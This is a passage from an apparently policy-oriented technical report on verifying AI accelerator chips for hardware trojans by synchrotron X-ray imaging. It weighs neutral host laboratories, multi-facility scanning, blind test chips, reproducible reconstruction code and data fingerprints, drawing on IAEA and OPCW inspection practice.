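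PSI is a public research institute with a known owner, and scientists from many countries work there and publish their results, so it would be a mistake to conclude that it is a front. A chip inspector could also check PSI's work more easily than Crypto AG's customers could check its machines. Those customers bought a sealed product and would have had to break its encryption to discover the flaw, whereas an inspector with the raw data can check the reconstruction and ask for another scan.

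The Crypto AG case is stronger evidence against relying on a country's reputation for neutrality. Swiss law and Swiss neutrality stayed the same throughout, and neither prevented two foreign agencies from owning the company. The Soviet Union and China suspected Crypto AG of links to the West and never bought its machines, which suggests that the states with the most to lose would want to examine a Swiss synchrotron for themselves.

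### The dispute over the Spiez laboratory

Switzerland's other hard case involves a laboratory that did its work properly. In March 2018 somebody poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia and asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) for help. The OPCW took its own samples and sent them to laboratories it had approved, which confirmed Britain's identification of the poison, a nerve agent from the Novichok group.

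Two days after the OPCW released its findings, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that the Swiss government's laboratory at Spiez had been among those that tested the samples. He claimed to have confidential information that the laboratory had found BZ, a drug that incapacitates people but doesn't usually kill them, and said that NATO countries had stocked BZ while Russia had not. The OPCW's director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, replied that a chemical used to make BZ had been present, but in a control sample that the OPCW had prepared to check the quality of the laboratories' work, and that it had nothing to do with Salisbury. The Spiez laboratory said that only the OPCW could comment on the claim.

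Lavrov's argument used a true detail from a confidential procedure and left out the context. Similarly, if inspectors slip a chip with a known trojan into a batch to test the laboratory, the owner or the inspector could later leak that the laboratory had found a trojan, without mentioning the test. To rebut the leak, the body that prepared the test chip would need a sealed record of it, dated before the scan, and permission to publish that record immediately. The laboratory would also need a contract that allows it to defend itself publicly.

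The dispute is not evidence that the Spiez laboratory was biased or wrong, or that being Swiss protected it. Russia did not accept the OPCW's conclusion, but it is hard to say how many other governments the BZ story swayed. The story did less damage than it could have because the OPCW, which is separate from the laboratory, knew which sample was which and could say so within days.

Spiez was also an alleged target of spies. On 13 April 2018, the day before Lavrov spoke, the Netherlands expelled four Russians whom it later identified as military intelligence officers. Dutch authorities had found them near the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague, in a car fitted with equipment for hacking wireless networks. According to the Dutch and American governments, the men had train tickets to Switzerland and planned to go on to Spiez. Russia denied that they were spying.

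The men never reached Switzerland, so we cannot judge from the episode how well the laboratory would have resisted them. It does suggest that a neutral laboratory becomes an intelligence target as soon as its findings matter to a major power. The Spiez laboratory works for the Swiss defence ministry and is used to keeping secrets. Most synchrotrons, by contrast, have open campuses with a constant flow of visiting scientists, and PSI offers its imaging tools to researchers and companies worldwide. A host for chip inspections would need a separate network, its own locked rooms and vetted staff, which would not fit easily with how these places normally operate.

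### What would keep a neutral host honest

A respected laboratory would have a lot to lose if it were caught faking a result for a foreign government. Scientists ran about 22,500 experiments at the Swiss Light Source in its first 24 years, and many would hesitate to return to a facility that had done this. If honesty is worth 0 to the laboratory, a secret payment 10 and exposure −990, then under the deterrence formula used earlier, a 1 per cent chance of detection would be enough to deter it.

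But a single employee could cheat without the rest of the laboratory. If an intelligence service has promised a technician money and a new life abroad, exposure might be worth only −10 to the technician, which raises the threshold to 50 per cent. Reputation also deters cheating only when people find out about it, and Crypto AG kept most of its customers for decades while cheating them.

Liability is an even weaker safeguard. A contract could make the laboratory pay damages for a false report or a leaked design, but no synchrotron could pay for the loss of a leading accelerator chip's design, let alone for a missed trojan in a rival's monitoring system. The host government could guarantee a larger sum, but whoever sued would still have to prove what happened, and swapping a chip may leave no evidence.

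The best safeguard is probably to bring observers from both sides into the building, which would reduce how much anyone has to trust the host. The observers could use the locks, shared logs and duplicate recorders proposed for a jointly run beamline. Using a facility in a neutral country would prevent either rival from using its own visa office, police or safety rules to keep the other's people out. The host's staff could also hold the third key and settle minor disputes, such as whether a vibration justified repeating a scan.

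Observers would make infiltration harder to prevent, since each delegation would presumably include intelligence officers. The host could confine both delegations to the area around the chip, choose the staff for each shift at random, and never leave anyone alone with the sample or the data.

### Sanctions and export controls

Sanctions may forbid a willing host to handle one side's chips. Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions on Russia four days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began in February 2022. The Swiss government considered these economic measures compatible with military neutrality. The sanctions restrict exporting advanced technology to Russia and providing related technical help, so without an exemption, a Swiss laboratory might be able to receive a Russian chip but not send it back.

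In August 2022 Russia refused to let Switzerland represent Ukraine's diplomatic interests in Moscow, saying that Switzerland was no longer neutral. Switzerland disagreed, but a go-between needs the consent of both sides, so it could not take the role.

American export controls can affect a laboratory in a neutral country because they apply to American technology abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. It exempted 18 close partners, including Sweden, but not Switzerland or Brazil. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply. Had the rule taken effect, it would have given Switzerland and Brazil, the two candidates outside NATO, a reason to please Washington.

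That same month the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could violate American rules, since Huawei had probably relied on American technology to make them. It said it did not intend to act against anyone who obtained such a chip only to analyse it, for example by destructive testing. This is a hopeful precedent because it shows that a government can restrict a rival's chips and still allow inspection. But a laboratory relying on that assurance would depend on US permission to inspect Chinese chips.

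The owner's export rules may be the bigger problem. A state that wanted to hide a trojan could deny its own company a licence to send the chip abroad and blame the law. An inspecting state could use sanctions to keep its rival's chips from passing inspection. The agreement could deal with both by treating a refused licence as a refused inspection and holding the government that refused it responsible. If licences were issued in advance, the host's government would have to issue them too, and they would have to cover the chip, its data, the observers and the payments.

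### A neutral authority without its own synchrotron

Some of these difficulties come from asking one institution both to run the machine and to judge the chip. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) suggest that neutral third-party verification authorities and privacy-preserving ways of sharing data could help overcome the chip industry's secrecy. Imaging is only part of their subject. They consider attacks at every stage from design to manufacturing and conclude that no single countermeasure gives enough protection. They therefore recommend several layers of defence, with the most demanding checks for the chips whose compromise would do the most damage. They hope that shared methods open to outside audit would allow even geopolitical competitors to cooperate.

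Such an authority would not need to own a synchrotron. It could work as the OPCW did with Spiez, by drawing the sample, adding test chips, hiring beamtime and announcing the result. The laboratory would hand over the raw data without giving a verdict, and ideally without knowing whose chip it had scanned, though an experienced beamline scientist might still recognise the manufacturer from the wiring.

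Separating the two jobs would give governments more choice about whom to trust. Few synchrotrons are suitable, but governments could recruit an authority's staff from almost anywhere and let each rival veto appointments. The authority would need the same independence and protection from infiltration as the laboratory, and it would know more than the laboratory because it would hold the layout and the list of test chips.

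A facility in a neutral country would have to ration beamtime, which is a practical reason to adopt the tiers that Ilhan and colleagues propose. The Swiss Light Source scheduled 960 hours for users in 2025, when its restart took up most of the year. At the 2019 scanning speed, one beamline could have completed 16 fine scans in that time, each covering a square 40 micrometres wide.

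## Imaging the same chips at more than one facility

Two rivals that can't agree on one trustworthy host could use two facilities and compare the results. Beamtime is already scarce, so they would have to decide how to divide it. Both facilities could image the same chip, each could image different chips from one batch, or each state could pick some of its rival's chips at random and image them at home. Nobody appears to have published a plan for doing any of this with synchrotrons, so the case for it rests on statistics and on how nuclear and chemical inspectors use their laboratories.

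### The same chip twice, or different chips

Imaging the same chip at two facilities is the best way to expose a dishonest host. If one facility finds an extra wire and the other finds nothing at the same spot, at least one of them is wrong, and the chip can be examined again. However, the second journey gives more people a chance to swap the chip. The first host could also scan the chip honestly and then damage or alter it, so that an honest second host gets a different result and appears to be lying. Observers would have to stay with the chip from the first scan to the last.

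Sending different chips to each facility avoids this and lets both work at once. But if one facility finds a trojan and the other doesn't, both may be right, because a saboteur may have altered only some of the chips. The results contradict each other only if the trojan is in the design, since every chip would then have it in the same place.

Suppose the two sides can make 300 scans in total, 1 per cent of the chips are altered, and an honest facility always recognises an altered chip. If both facilities are honest, scanning 300 different chips, 150 at each facility, has a 95 per cent chance of finding an altered one, compared with 78 per cent for scanning the same 150 chips at both. If one host passes every chip, both methods have a 78 per cent chance, because the honest facility scans 150 chips either way, but only the repeated scans would show that the other host had given a false result.

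One compromise is to send each facility mostly different chips but secretly send a few to both. A host that cheats only when it expects to go unnoticed would then risk being caught on any chip. But if 30 chips went to both, there would be only a 26 per cent chance that at least one of them was altered, so a host that lies only about altered chips would usually go undetected. The overlap would work much better if the inspectors included chips they had altered themselves.

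### Taking the chips home

An inspector that images chips at its own synchrotron doesn't have to trust a foreign host. It still has to select the chips itself and guard them in transit, but it can then scan for as long as it likes without telling the owner where it is looking. It can also strip the chips afterwards and check the X-ray images with an electron microscope. If the owner doesn't want the chips back, the inspector may not need a synchrotron. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors using electron microscopes would need several samples of each layer anyway, to remove noise from the images.

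The owner loses confidentiality because it can't limit the inspector to certain regions, place an information barrier between the inspector and the image, or make sure the data is deleted. Home imaging therefore best suits a verification chip with a published design or a chip the rival could buy in a shop.

Owners of secret chips may refuse to send them abroad for imaging. The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 on the condition that no sample collected in the United States be sent abroad for analysis. The convention requires two laboratories for any analysis away from the site, so the United States arranged to have two approved laboratories of its own. An inspector that distrusts a chip's owner, however, wants the chip analysed outside the owner's country.

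Imaging a chip at home also does little to persuade anyone else. Baker observes that evidence in nuclear arms control is often suggestive but not internationally credible because, for example, documents from a national intelligence agency might be fake. An image from the accuser's own synchrotron has the same problem. The accuser could even have added the trojan to a real chip with an ion beam, which engineers use to cut and connect wires in finished chips.

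The owner could protect itself by imaging each chip before handing it over and depositing a fingerprint of the raw data with a third party. If the inspector later announced a trojan, the owner could produce its own earlier image of the same spot. Other governments could then compare two sets of data, though they might still not know whom to believe. The owner would have to image every chip the inspector might select, or at least the selected ones before they left the country.

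### What a larger sample cannot fix

A sample of 300 chips is enough only if the facility judges each one correctly. If an honest facility misses half of the altered chips, the inspector needs about 600 for the same 95 per cent chance of finding one. If the inspector uses only one facility and it passes every altered chip, the chance is zero however many chips the inspector sends.

An inspector usually won't know whether the host is corrupt. If it puts the probability at 10 per cent, imaging 300 chips gives it about an 86 per cent chance of exposing an altered one, and no number of chips can raise that above 90 per cent. Using a second facility can raise it further, if the same cause doesn't corrupt both hosts. The table assumes each host has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt. In the middle column, half of that risk comes from a cause that would corrupt all the hosts at once, such as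 a spy in a company that prepares the chips for all of them. The last column assumes instead that each facility has an independent 10 per cent chance of leaking the design.

| Facilities | All corrupt, separate causes | All corrupt, half the risk shared | All corrupt, one shared cause | At least one leaks the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 10% | 19% |
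| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% | 27% |

A third facility hardly improves integrity once the hosts share half the risk, but it still makes a leak more likely. The owner of a secret chip therefore has good reason to resist extra facilities, even if it has nothing to hide from the inspector.

Imaging 300 whole chips is far beyond present capacity. At the 2019 rate, 300 chips of one square centimetre each would keep one instrument busy for about 130,000 years. Even the 10,000-fold increase in X-rays that Levi and Aeppli hope for would only cut this to 13 years. Scanning a single field 40 micrometres wide on each of the 300 chips would take about two years of uninterrupted beamtime in total at the 2019 rate, and would find an altered chip only if the inspectors had chosen a field containing the alteration.

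Partial scans are more useful against a trojan in the design, because it would be on every chip and the inspectors could scan a different field on each one. Three hundred fields would cover about half a square millimetre, which might be enough for the module that holds the secret keys. The facilities could divide up the fields and secretly duplicate some. If a saboteur altered only one chip in a hundred, the changes would be much harder to find this way, and guarding the chips between the factory and the data centre is probably a better defence.

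### How nuclear and chemical inspectors use several laboratories

The IAEA looks for undeclared nuclear work by wiping surfaces with cotton cloths. It says it can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of nuclear material on the cloths. According to *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand*, its own laboratory in Seibersdorf, Austria, can analyse no more than a fifth of these samples, so laboratories in member states analyse the rest. *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) lists 26 qualified laboratories in the agency's network, including some in the United States, China and Russia. The IAEA regularly runs exercises to compare their results.

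Wagman writes in *Life cycle of a sample* that the IAEA replaces each sample's identity with a code before distributing the sample. Cooley, Kuhn and Donohue write in *The IAEA Environmental Sampling Programme* that the aim is to keep analysts from knowing which country or facility it came from. A laboratory that wanted to protect an ally would have to guess which results to falsify.

A code could hide where an inspector had found a chip, whether another facility had imaged it and whether it was a test, although the chip's wiring might still reveal its designer. If several countries in the agreement used the same model of verification chip, the laboratory wouldn't know whose chip it was imaging.

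Cooley and colleagues also describe how the agency first takes samples to establish a baseline for each facility, then compares later samples with it. Chip inspectors could image the first deliveries of a chip thoroughly and later ones more briefly. Comparing the images would reveal a change between deliveries, but a trojan present in the first deliveries would become part of the baseline.

The OPCW has stricter rules for using more than one laboratory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, inspectors choose what to inspect, and the inspected state may keep part of every sample. If a sample can't be analyzed on site, at least two approved laboratories must analyze it and return whatever they don't use. The OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis* describes splitting a sample into eight portions. The inspected state receives one, the inspectors use two on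 site, and they set aside five in case outside laboratories need them.

Nobody can split a chip into eight identical portions, so the nearest equivalent is eight chips from one silicon wafer, the disc on which a factory makes many chips at once. Each side could keep a sealed chip from the wafer in case of a dispute. This would protect an owner against a false claim that the design contains a trojan, because a trojan in the design should also be in the sealed chip. It wouldn't help with a claim that somebody had altered one particular chip, so the facilities would have to image that chip in turn. Chemists often can't test the same sample twice, because their analysis uses it up.

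A diagram by Atas shows an OPCW laboratory receiving a sample with a blank, which is similar material without the suspected chemical, and a control, which contains something the organisers added. If the laboratory reports a nerve agent in the blank, or misses what is in the control, the OPCW has reason to doubt its other results. The OPCW also keeps secret which laboratories work on a particular case, according to its *Designated Laboratories*. Secrecy would be difficult with synchrotrons, because few are suitable and visiting scientists would notice the guards.

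### Blind test chips

OPCW laboratories also have to pass regular proficiency tests to become and remain eligible for real samples. Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons* reports that scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California had 15 days to identify suspicious compounds in six samples. A laboratory normally takes part at least once a year and needs three As, or two As and a B, in its last three tests. If it fails, the OPCW can suspend it or withdraw its approval, and in either case stops sending it real samples.

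The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories, four of them suspended, in 24 countries. Their test grades since 2023 include several Cs and a D, so the tests catch poor work. The United States, Russia, China and Iran all have laboratories on the list, so hostile states can accept a common technical examination, though they may not trust each other's laboratories with samples from a real dispute.

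The states could test a synchrotron laboratory blind by submitting some chips with known defects and others known to be clean, without telling the laboratory which are which. The defects should resemble plausible trojans, such as an added wire, a missing connection or a substituted logic gate. They should be in different layers, because a facility may image the top of a chip better than the bottom.

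Convincing test chips would be hard to make. Adding a wire with an ion beam leaves marks, and a laboratory could learn to look for the marks instead of the wire. Having the factory print the defect would be better. A factory's pattern for a small chip normally contains several copies of it, which are printed together, so the organisers could alter one copy in the pattern. Altered and ordinary chips would then come from the same wafer and look the same from the outside.

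A chip known to be clean is harder to obtain than one with a known defect, because the organisers know which wire they added but cannot be sure that nobody else added a trojan. A "clean" test chip would have to be a simple one with a published design, and several facilities would need to have examined the chip already.

The OPCW divides the work of running its tests between laboratories. In the round completed in early 2026, a South Korean laboratory helped prepare the samples and a Spanish one helped evaluate the results (OPCW, 2026). Chip inspectors could likewise have one country make the test chips and another grade the answers. The country that made the chips would know the answers, so its synchrotron, and perhaps those of its allies, should not take part in that round. It would also deposit a sealed record of the defects to guard against another dispute like the one over Spiez.

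A convincing test would take a lot of beamtime. If a facility found the planted defect in all 29 test chips, inspectors could be 95 per cent confident that it missed fewer than one in ten defects of that kind. At the 2019 rate, scanning one field on each chip would take 1,740 hours, nearly twice the time the Swiss Light Source scheduled for all its users in 2025. If inspectors used only six test chips, the number of samples in the Livermore test, they could conclude from a perfect score only that the facility probably missed fewer than four in ten.

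Blind tests are better at measuring competence than honesty. A host protecting its own country's trojan knows what the trojan looks like and where it is. It can pass the tests by reporting every planted defect truthfully, then falsify a single field when the real chip arrives. The tests are more likely to catch a host that invents a trojan in a rival's chip, because it might choose a chip that the organisers have good reason to believe is clean. They are also more likely to catch a spy who has orders to pass every chip from a certain factory but doesn't know where the trojan is.

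### What could corrupt two facilities at once

A common-mode failure is one cause that corrupts several supposedly independent checks. Two synchrotrons on different continents may have more in common than their addresses suggest:

- **The same detector maker.** Dectris, for example, supplies synchrotrons in many countries. A hidden circuit or an honest design flaw in one of its detectors could affect all of them.
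- **The same code.** If both facilities use one reconstruction program, both images will contain its errors. Running several independent programs would help.
- **The same sample handler.** A contractor who polishes all the chips, or a courier who carries them, could substitute clean ones before either facility began work.
- **The same layout file.** If somebody has altered the file, both facilities will compare a good image with a bad reference.
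- **The same ally.** Two host governments may depend on one powerful state for protection, intelligence or trade, and give in to the same request.

Counting laboratories can be misleading. *Network of Analytical Laboratories*, a page from the Savannah River National Laboratory, says that seven American laboratories belong to the IAEA's network, more than a quarter of the total. Fourteen of the OPCW's 29 laboratories are in NATO countries. If the OPCW picked two at random, both would be in NATO countries about one time in five. Russia would hardly regard those two as independent, even if neither had done anything wrong.

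Some cooperation between laboratories raises standards but can also make their mistakes more alike. For example, laboratories exchange staff through the OPCW's twinning programme, and OPCW-approved laboratories share methods and expertise. Synchrotron scientists already form a small community whose members read the same papers and often move between the same facilities.

Rivals could reduce the overlap by having each facility use detectors from a different maker and by sending separate teams to deliver and prepare the chips. They could also choose one host friendly to the owner and one friendly to the inspector. If both report a clean chip, the inspector can have some confidence in the result, because the host friendly to it had a reason to find a trojan. If both report a trojan, the owner will struggle to dismiss the finding as a plot. This may be more useful than ordinary independence,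 since the same government could bribe two neutral hosts, whereas hosts with opposing loyalties would rarely want to tell the same lie. However, they will probably disagree more often.

A different kind of instrument would also help. In 2023 NIST, the American standards institute, announced a tabletop X-ray scanner that can image details as small as 160 nanometres without cutting up the chip. An electron microscope's beam strikes a metal plate attached to the chip, and the plate emits X-rays through the circuits. The team compared an image with the original design and found a nearly exact match. The scanner's sensors also show promise for identifying the chemical elements in each layer.

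The scanner's resolution is much coarser than a synchrotron's, and a scan took about three weeks, though the team hoped to bring this below an hour. It might be good enough for a verification chip with large wires, and each state could own a scanner. The scanner doesn't share a synchrotron's electron ring or ptychography software, so the same flaw would be less likely to affect both.

### When the results differ

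Two honest facilities will sometimes produce different images of the same chip. The most common reason is probably a difference in resolution. If one facility can resolve details as small as 20 nanometres and the other only 50, a narrow wire may appear only in the first image. The analysts can test this by blurring the sharper image to match the coarser one. If the wire disappears, the two images are consistent, and the analysts should rely on the sharper one.

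Misalignment can cause a false alarm too. An error of 0.1 per cent in an image's scale adds up to 40 nanometres across a field 40 micrometres wide, enough to put a wire where its neighbour should be. One facility may also have imaged the wrong memory cell, so each scan should include landmarks that both sides agreed on.

X-rays from the first facility can trap electric charge in the insulation around the chip's transistors, and a large dose may alter some of the materials. The second facility would then be imaging a slightly different chip. To measure the change, the facilities could record the dose at every spot and both scan an uncontroversial part of the chip for comparison.

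The two sides need to agree on what counts as a discrepancy before either knows which answer it would prefer. They might ignore rough edges but investigate any added, missing or moved wire above a certain size. A low limit produces false alarms, but a high one lets an adversary who knows it make a trojan small enough to escape investigation. Suppose each field contains 10,000 wire segments and the software wrongly flags one in 100,000. Over 300 fields, the inspectors would have about 30 false alarms. The OPCW considers false positives one of the biggest challenges in its own analysis, since wrongly reporting a banned chemical has far-reaching political consequences.

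When the IAEA gets a result that doesn't fit a state's declaration, it measures again, takes new samples and asks the operator for more information. Chip inspectors could similarly start by having both facilities rescan the disputed field beside a reference object. If the facilities still disagreed, a third laboratory could scan the field along with several undisputed ones, without knowing which was disputed. With three independent hosts, each with a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, the probability that most of them are corrupt is 2.8 per cent. That is lower than for a single host, but the losing side may still not accept a majority decision.

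Cutting into the chip would give better evidence than a vote. An operator could use an ion beam to remove thin slices at the disputed spot and photograph each new surface with an electron microscope while representatives of both states watch. Either state could bring its own microscope. The cut would reveal only a few micrometres of the design, so the owner of a secret chip might find it easier to accept than another full scan.

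The cut also destroys the evidence, so it has to come last. Before the cut, both sides should sign a record of its exact position and agree on what they would expect to see with and without a trojan. If the operator misses the spot, a sealed chip from the same wafer could replace the damaged one, but only if the alleged trojan is in the design.

Some disputes will remain unresolved even after these steps. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors attach differing observations to their report, and the inspected state can add its comments. If uncertainties remain, the OPCW's director-general asks the state for clarification and, if that fails, informs the organisation's executive council. Two rivals without such a council would need a default rule. They could keep the disputed chip out of service and, if the alleged trojan is in the design, stop relying on every chip of that model until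 they cut one open.

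## Open reconstruction code and published raw data

When two facilities disagree about a chip, or when the states have access to only one facility, they can still check part of the work without another scan. Few countries have a suitable synchrotron, but many have the computers to turn its raw data into an image. If the host hands over the raw data and the reconstruction program, the other side or a university in a third country can compute the image again and see whether the same wires appear. The value of this check depends on how the program works and what it assumes.

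### How the computer finds the image

It is easy to calculate the diffraction pattern of a known object. Reconstruction has to work backwards from the patterns to an unknown object, which mathematicians call an inverse problem. It starts from a forward model, a formula that predicts what the detector should record. For one exposure in ptychography, the formula is:

I = |F(P × O)|²

O describes how much each point in the lit patch of the chip weakens and delays the X-rays. P, the probe, describes the beam. Multiplying them gives the wave that leaves the chip. F is the Fourier transform, which breaks a picture into simple waves of different spacings and directions. This transform happens physically as the X-rays spread out on the way to the detector. The detector can only count X-rays, so it records the squared magnitude I but not the phase, which is the position of the wave's crests and troughs.

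Many different objects could produce the same single pattern, so the program relies on the overlap between exposures to tell them apart.

The program guesses the beam and the chip, then predicts the wave that should reach the detector. In the simplest methods, it keeps the predicted phase, replaces the predicted magnitude with the square root of the measured count, and transforms the result back to improve both guesses. It repeats this for every exposure until the predictions stop getting closer to the data. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (Kang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used 1,000 rounds for each orientation of a chip made with a 16-nanometre process.

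This produces one projection per orientation, a flat view in which everything along the beam's path overlaps, as in a medical X-ray. In the tomographic step, the program aligns the projections and combines them into a three-dimensional volume.

### The directions that the beam misses

Each projection supplies one flat slice of the volume's Fourier transform, perpendicular to the beam, and the slice turns with the chip. Because the beam is 61 degrees from the axis of rotation, the slices miss a double cone that extends 29 degrees from that axis and contains about an eighth of all directions. They would cover every direction if the beam could pass through the chip edge-on.

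The missing cone holds detail that changes mainly with depth. Fang, Levitan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Advanced Brain Tissue Imaging via Data-Consistent Diffusion Priors in Laminographic X-Ray Nanoimaging* that structures look stretched along the axis and neighbouring layers blur into each other. On a chip, a thin gap between a wire and the connector beneath it could be hard to see, even though it would break the circuit.

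Under a rule that Fang and colleagues use, the number of orientations should be at least π times the object's thickness times the tangent of the beam's angle, divided by the resolution. The circuits that Kang and colleagues imaged were 3.92 micrometres thick, and each point in their image was 27.2 nanometres wide. They therefore needed about 820 orientations, and they recorded 2,000.

### What another party can recompute

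At each of those 2,000 orientations, the beam stopped at about 200 positions, and each pattern had 512 by 512 pixels. At two bytes each, the resulting 105 billion or so values would take up about 210 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A rival government could easily repeat the reconstruction. For a block of circuits 4.4 micrometres wide, computing the projections took about four hours on ten gaming graphics cards, and combining them took another 13 minutes.

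If the inspecting state runs the published code on the published raw data and gets the same image as the host, it knows that the host did not alter the image afterwards. This check does not prove that the data came from the chip under inspection, because a host that forged the measurements or scanned a clean substitute could let everyone recompute the same false image.

The host also has to release its settings. Kang and colleagues made one smoothing term 100 times weaker in the part of the chip with the finest circuits, and displayed some layers with a different range of brightness. They had good reasons, but a dishonest host could use similar choices to smooth away a faint wire or make it too dark to notice. *PtyRAD* (2025), which describes a newer reconstruction program, comes with the full parameter file for each image, and a chip inspection should require the same.

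Even without tampering, two computers may produce slightly different images from the same data and code. Graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, and some programs start from random noise. Both sides should use the same random starting values and agree in advance on how large a difference they will tolerate.

### Fingerprints of the data

Recomputing the image is useful only if both sides start from the same data. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into a 32-byte fingerprint. Changing one count in one pattern gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint as the first. Fingerprints for all 400,000 patterns in the experiment by Kang and colleagues would total less than 13 megabytes. The host could send them during the scan without revealing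 anything about the circuit.

The host should first hand over the fingerprints, then both sides should freeze the program and its settings, and no one should compute an image until both steps are done. Otherwise a host that sees an unwelcome wire could discard the patterns that show it best and blame the detector, or try different settings until the wire fades.

The host can also combine the fingerprints in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and continue until only one remains. If it publishes that one, it can later release any single pattern with 19 intermediate fingerprints, and anyone can confirm that the pattern belonged to the original set. An owner could use this to settle a dispute about one wire without releasing the data for the whole chip.

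The layout file needs extra protection because an inspector that had stolen what it believed to be the layout could check whether the copy was genuine by comparing its fingerprint with the owner's. The owner can prevent this by adding a long secret random number to the file before computing the fingerprint. The raw data don't need this because they already contain random noise that nobody could guess.

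### Which programs to use

*PtychoShelves, a versatile high-level framework for high-performance analysis of ptychographic data* (Wakonig, Stadler and colleagues, 2020) describes the program that researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI) use, including for the chip images by Kang and colleagues. Anyone can read its code, but PSI's *Academic License Agreement* for its ptychography package permits only academic, non-commercial use. An arms inspection is hardly academic research, so the two states would need PSI's permission to use the program.

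PtychoShelves also runs in MATLAB, a commercial program whose American developer keeps most of the source code secret. In 2020 two universities in Harbin lost access to MATLAB because of US export restrictions, so a Chinese inspector could not count on having it. PtyPy avoids both problems. *PtyLab.m/py/jl* (2023) describes it as an open-source framework written in Python, a free programming language. Open-source licences generally let anyone run and change a program for any purpose.

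If both programs show the same unexpected wire, a programming mistake is an unlikely explanation, but the programs are less independent than they look. Both offer the same two families of algorithm, the difference map and maximum likelihood. Pierre Thibault, who co-wrote PtyPy, also developed a maximum-likelihood method with Manuel Guizar-Sicairos, who co-wrote PtychoShelves. Programs written by different people can also share mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 such programs, all written to one specification, and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

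A newer program, *phaser* (Gilgenbach, Zhu and LeBeau, 2025), might be more independent. It is open-source, runs in Python and completes each round six times as fast as a widely used version of PtychoShelves. It was written for electron microscopes, so somebody would have to adapt it to X-rays and chips. The review *Electron Ptychography* (2025) lists many more open programs but warns that the list does not measure their accuracy or validity. The two states would have to test any program themselves, starting with simulated patterns from a circuit that they both know.

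### Checking the program that actually runs

A compiler turns the source code that people read into the machine code that a computer runs, so a host could publish the source code of one program and run another. Reproducible builds make this detectable. Programmers remove everything that normally varies between builds, such as the date and folder names, so that the same source, compiler and settings always produce an identical file. Each side then builds the program at home and compares the file's fingerprint with that of the program the host runs.

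This fails if both sides use the same corrupt compiler. Ken Thompson described such an attack in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His compiler recognised the program that checks passwords and added a backdoor to it. It also recognised the compiler's own source code and added both tricks to any new version it built. The attacker could then delete the tricks from the source, and anyone who read it would find nothing wrong, but every new compiler would still be corrupt. A compiler could similarly recognise the reconstruction program and make it erase one particular arrangement of wires.

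David A. Wheeler's answer, in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), and the longer *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), is to bring in a second compiler from a different source. The inspectors first confirm that the suspect compiler reproduces itself exactly when it compiles its own source code. The remaining steps are:

1. Use the second compiler to build the suspect compiler from its source code. The new version's machine code will look different, but it should do the same job.
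2. Use this new version to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with the original suspect compiler. If the original is honest, the two files will be identical to the last bit.

A match shows that the suspect compiler does what its source code specifies, so people can look for tricks by reading the source. The test works even if the second compiler has a backdoor, as long as it doesn't contain the same attack. Rival states are well placed to use this method, since each could supply a compiler that the other had no chance to corrupt.

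The method needs source code, so it cannot check MATLAB, which is closed-source. PtychoShelves and many similar programs also rely on Nvidia graphics processors, and parts of Nvidia's software are closed too. The inspectors could recompute a small disputed area on ordinary processors using only open software, though this would take longer.

How much of this effort is worthwhile depends on who holds the data. If each side has a full copy, each can write its own program and run it on its own computers, and a saboteur would have to corrupt both sides' systems in the same way. Reproducible builds and trustworthy compilers matter most when only one agreed program may read the data, as with an information barrier.

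### Assumptions built into the software

Even a program written in good faith can produce a misleading image, because it has to make assumptions about the directions missing from the data. A mild assumption is that neighbouring points are usually made of the same material. Levi and Aeppli hoped to go further and build in chip design rules, which specify, for example, how narrow a wire may be and how close it may come to the next one.

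Such rules can sharpen an image and shorten a scan, but they may also add details that a normal chip would have but this one lacks. A trojan made of ordinary wires obeys the design rules, so the rules would not necessarily erase it. But if the rules required every connector to reach its wire, the program could close a gap that a saboteur had left on purpose. Using the chip's own layout would be most dangerous, because the program could fill every poorly measured spot with whatever the owner had declared. Inspectors should therefore leave the layout out of the reconstruction and use it only for the final comparison.

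Kang and colleagues used a neural network to produce an image from far fewer orientations. The network starts with random settings, without training on other chips, and turns random noise into a three-dimensional image. The program calculates the projections this image would produce, compares them with the measured ones, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. It does this 1,500 times. The network's structure favours some kinds of image over others, and an extra penalty favours areas of uniform material with sharp edges, which suits a chip.

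Using 125 orientations instead of 2,000 cut the scan from 11 hours to 42 minutes, and the total time including computation from 15.4 hours to 1.6. The network's image was closer to the full 2,000-orientation image than a conventional reconstruction from the same 125 orientations was. Kang and colleagues thought it showed some fine details more clearly than the full image. If the fine scans of 2019 allowed the same sixteenfold saving, covering a square centimetre would take about 27 years instead of 430, so inspectors would have a strong reason to use the method.

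These results provide little evidence about trojans, though. Kang and colleagues had no layout to compare with, so they treated the full reconstruction as the truth. They left out the layers where it was too ambiguous to tell metal from empty space, which are the layers where an inspector would most want to know whether the data supported the network's output. They also found that fine features deteriorated catastrophically when they removed one filter from the program, so a change to one processing step can determine whether the smallest wires are visible.

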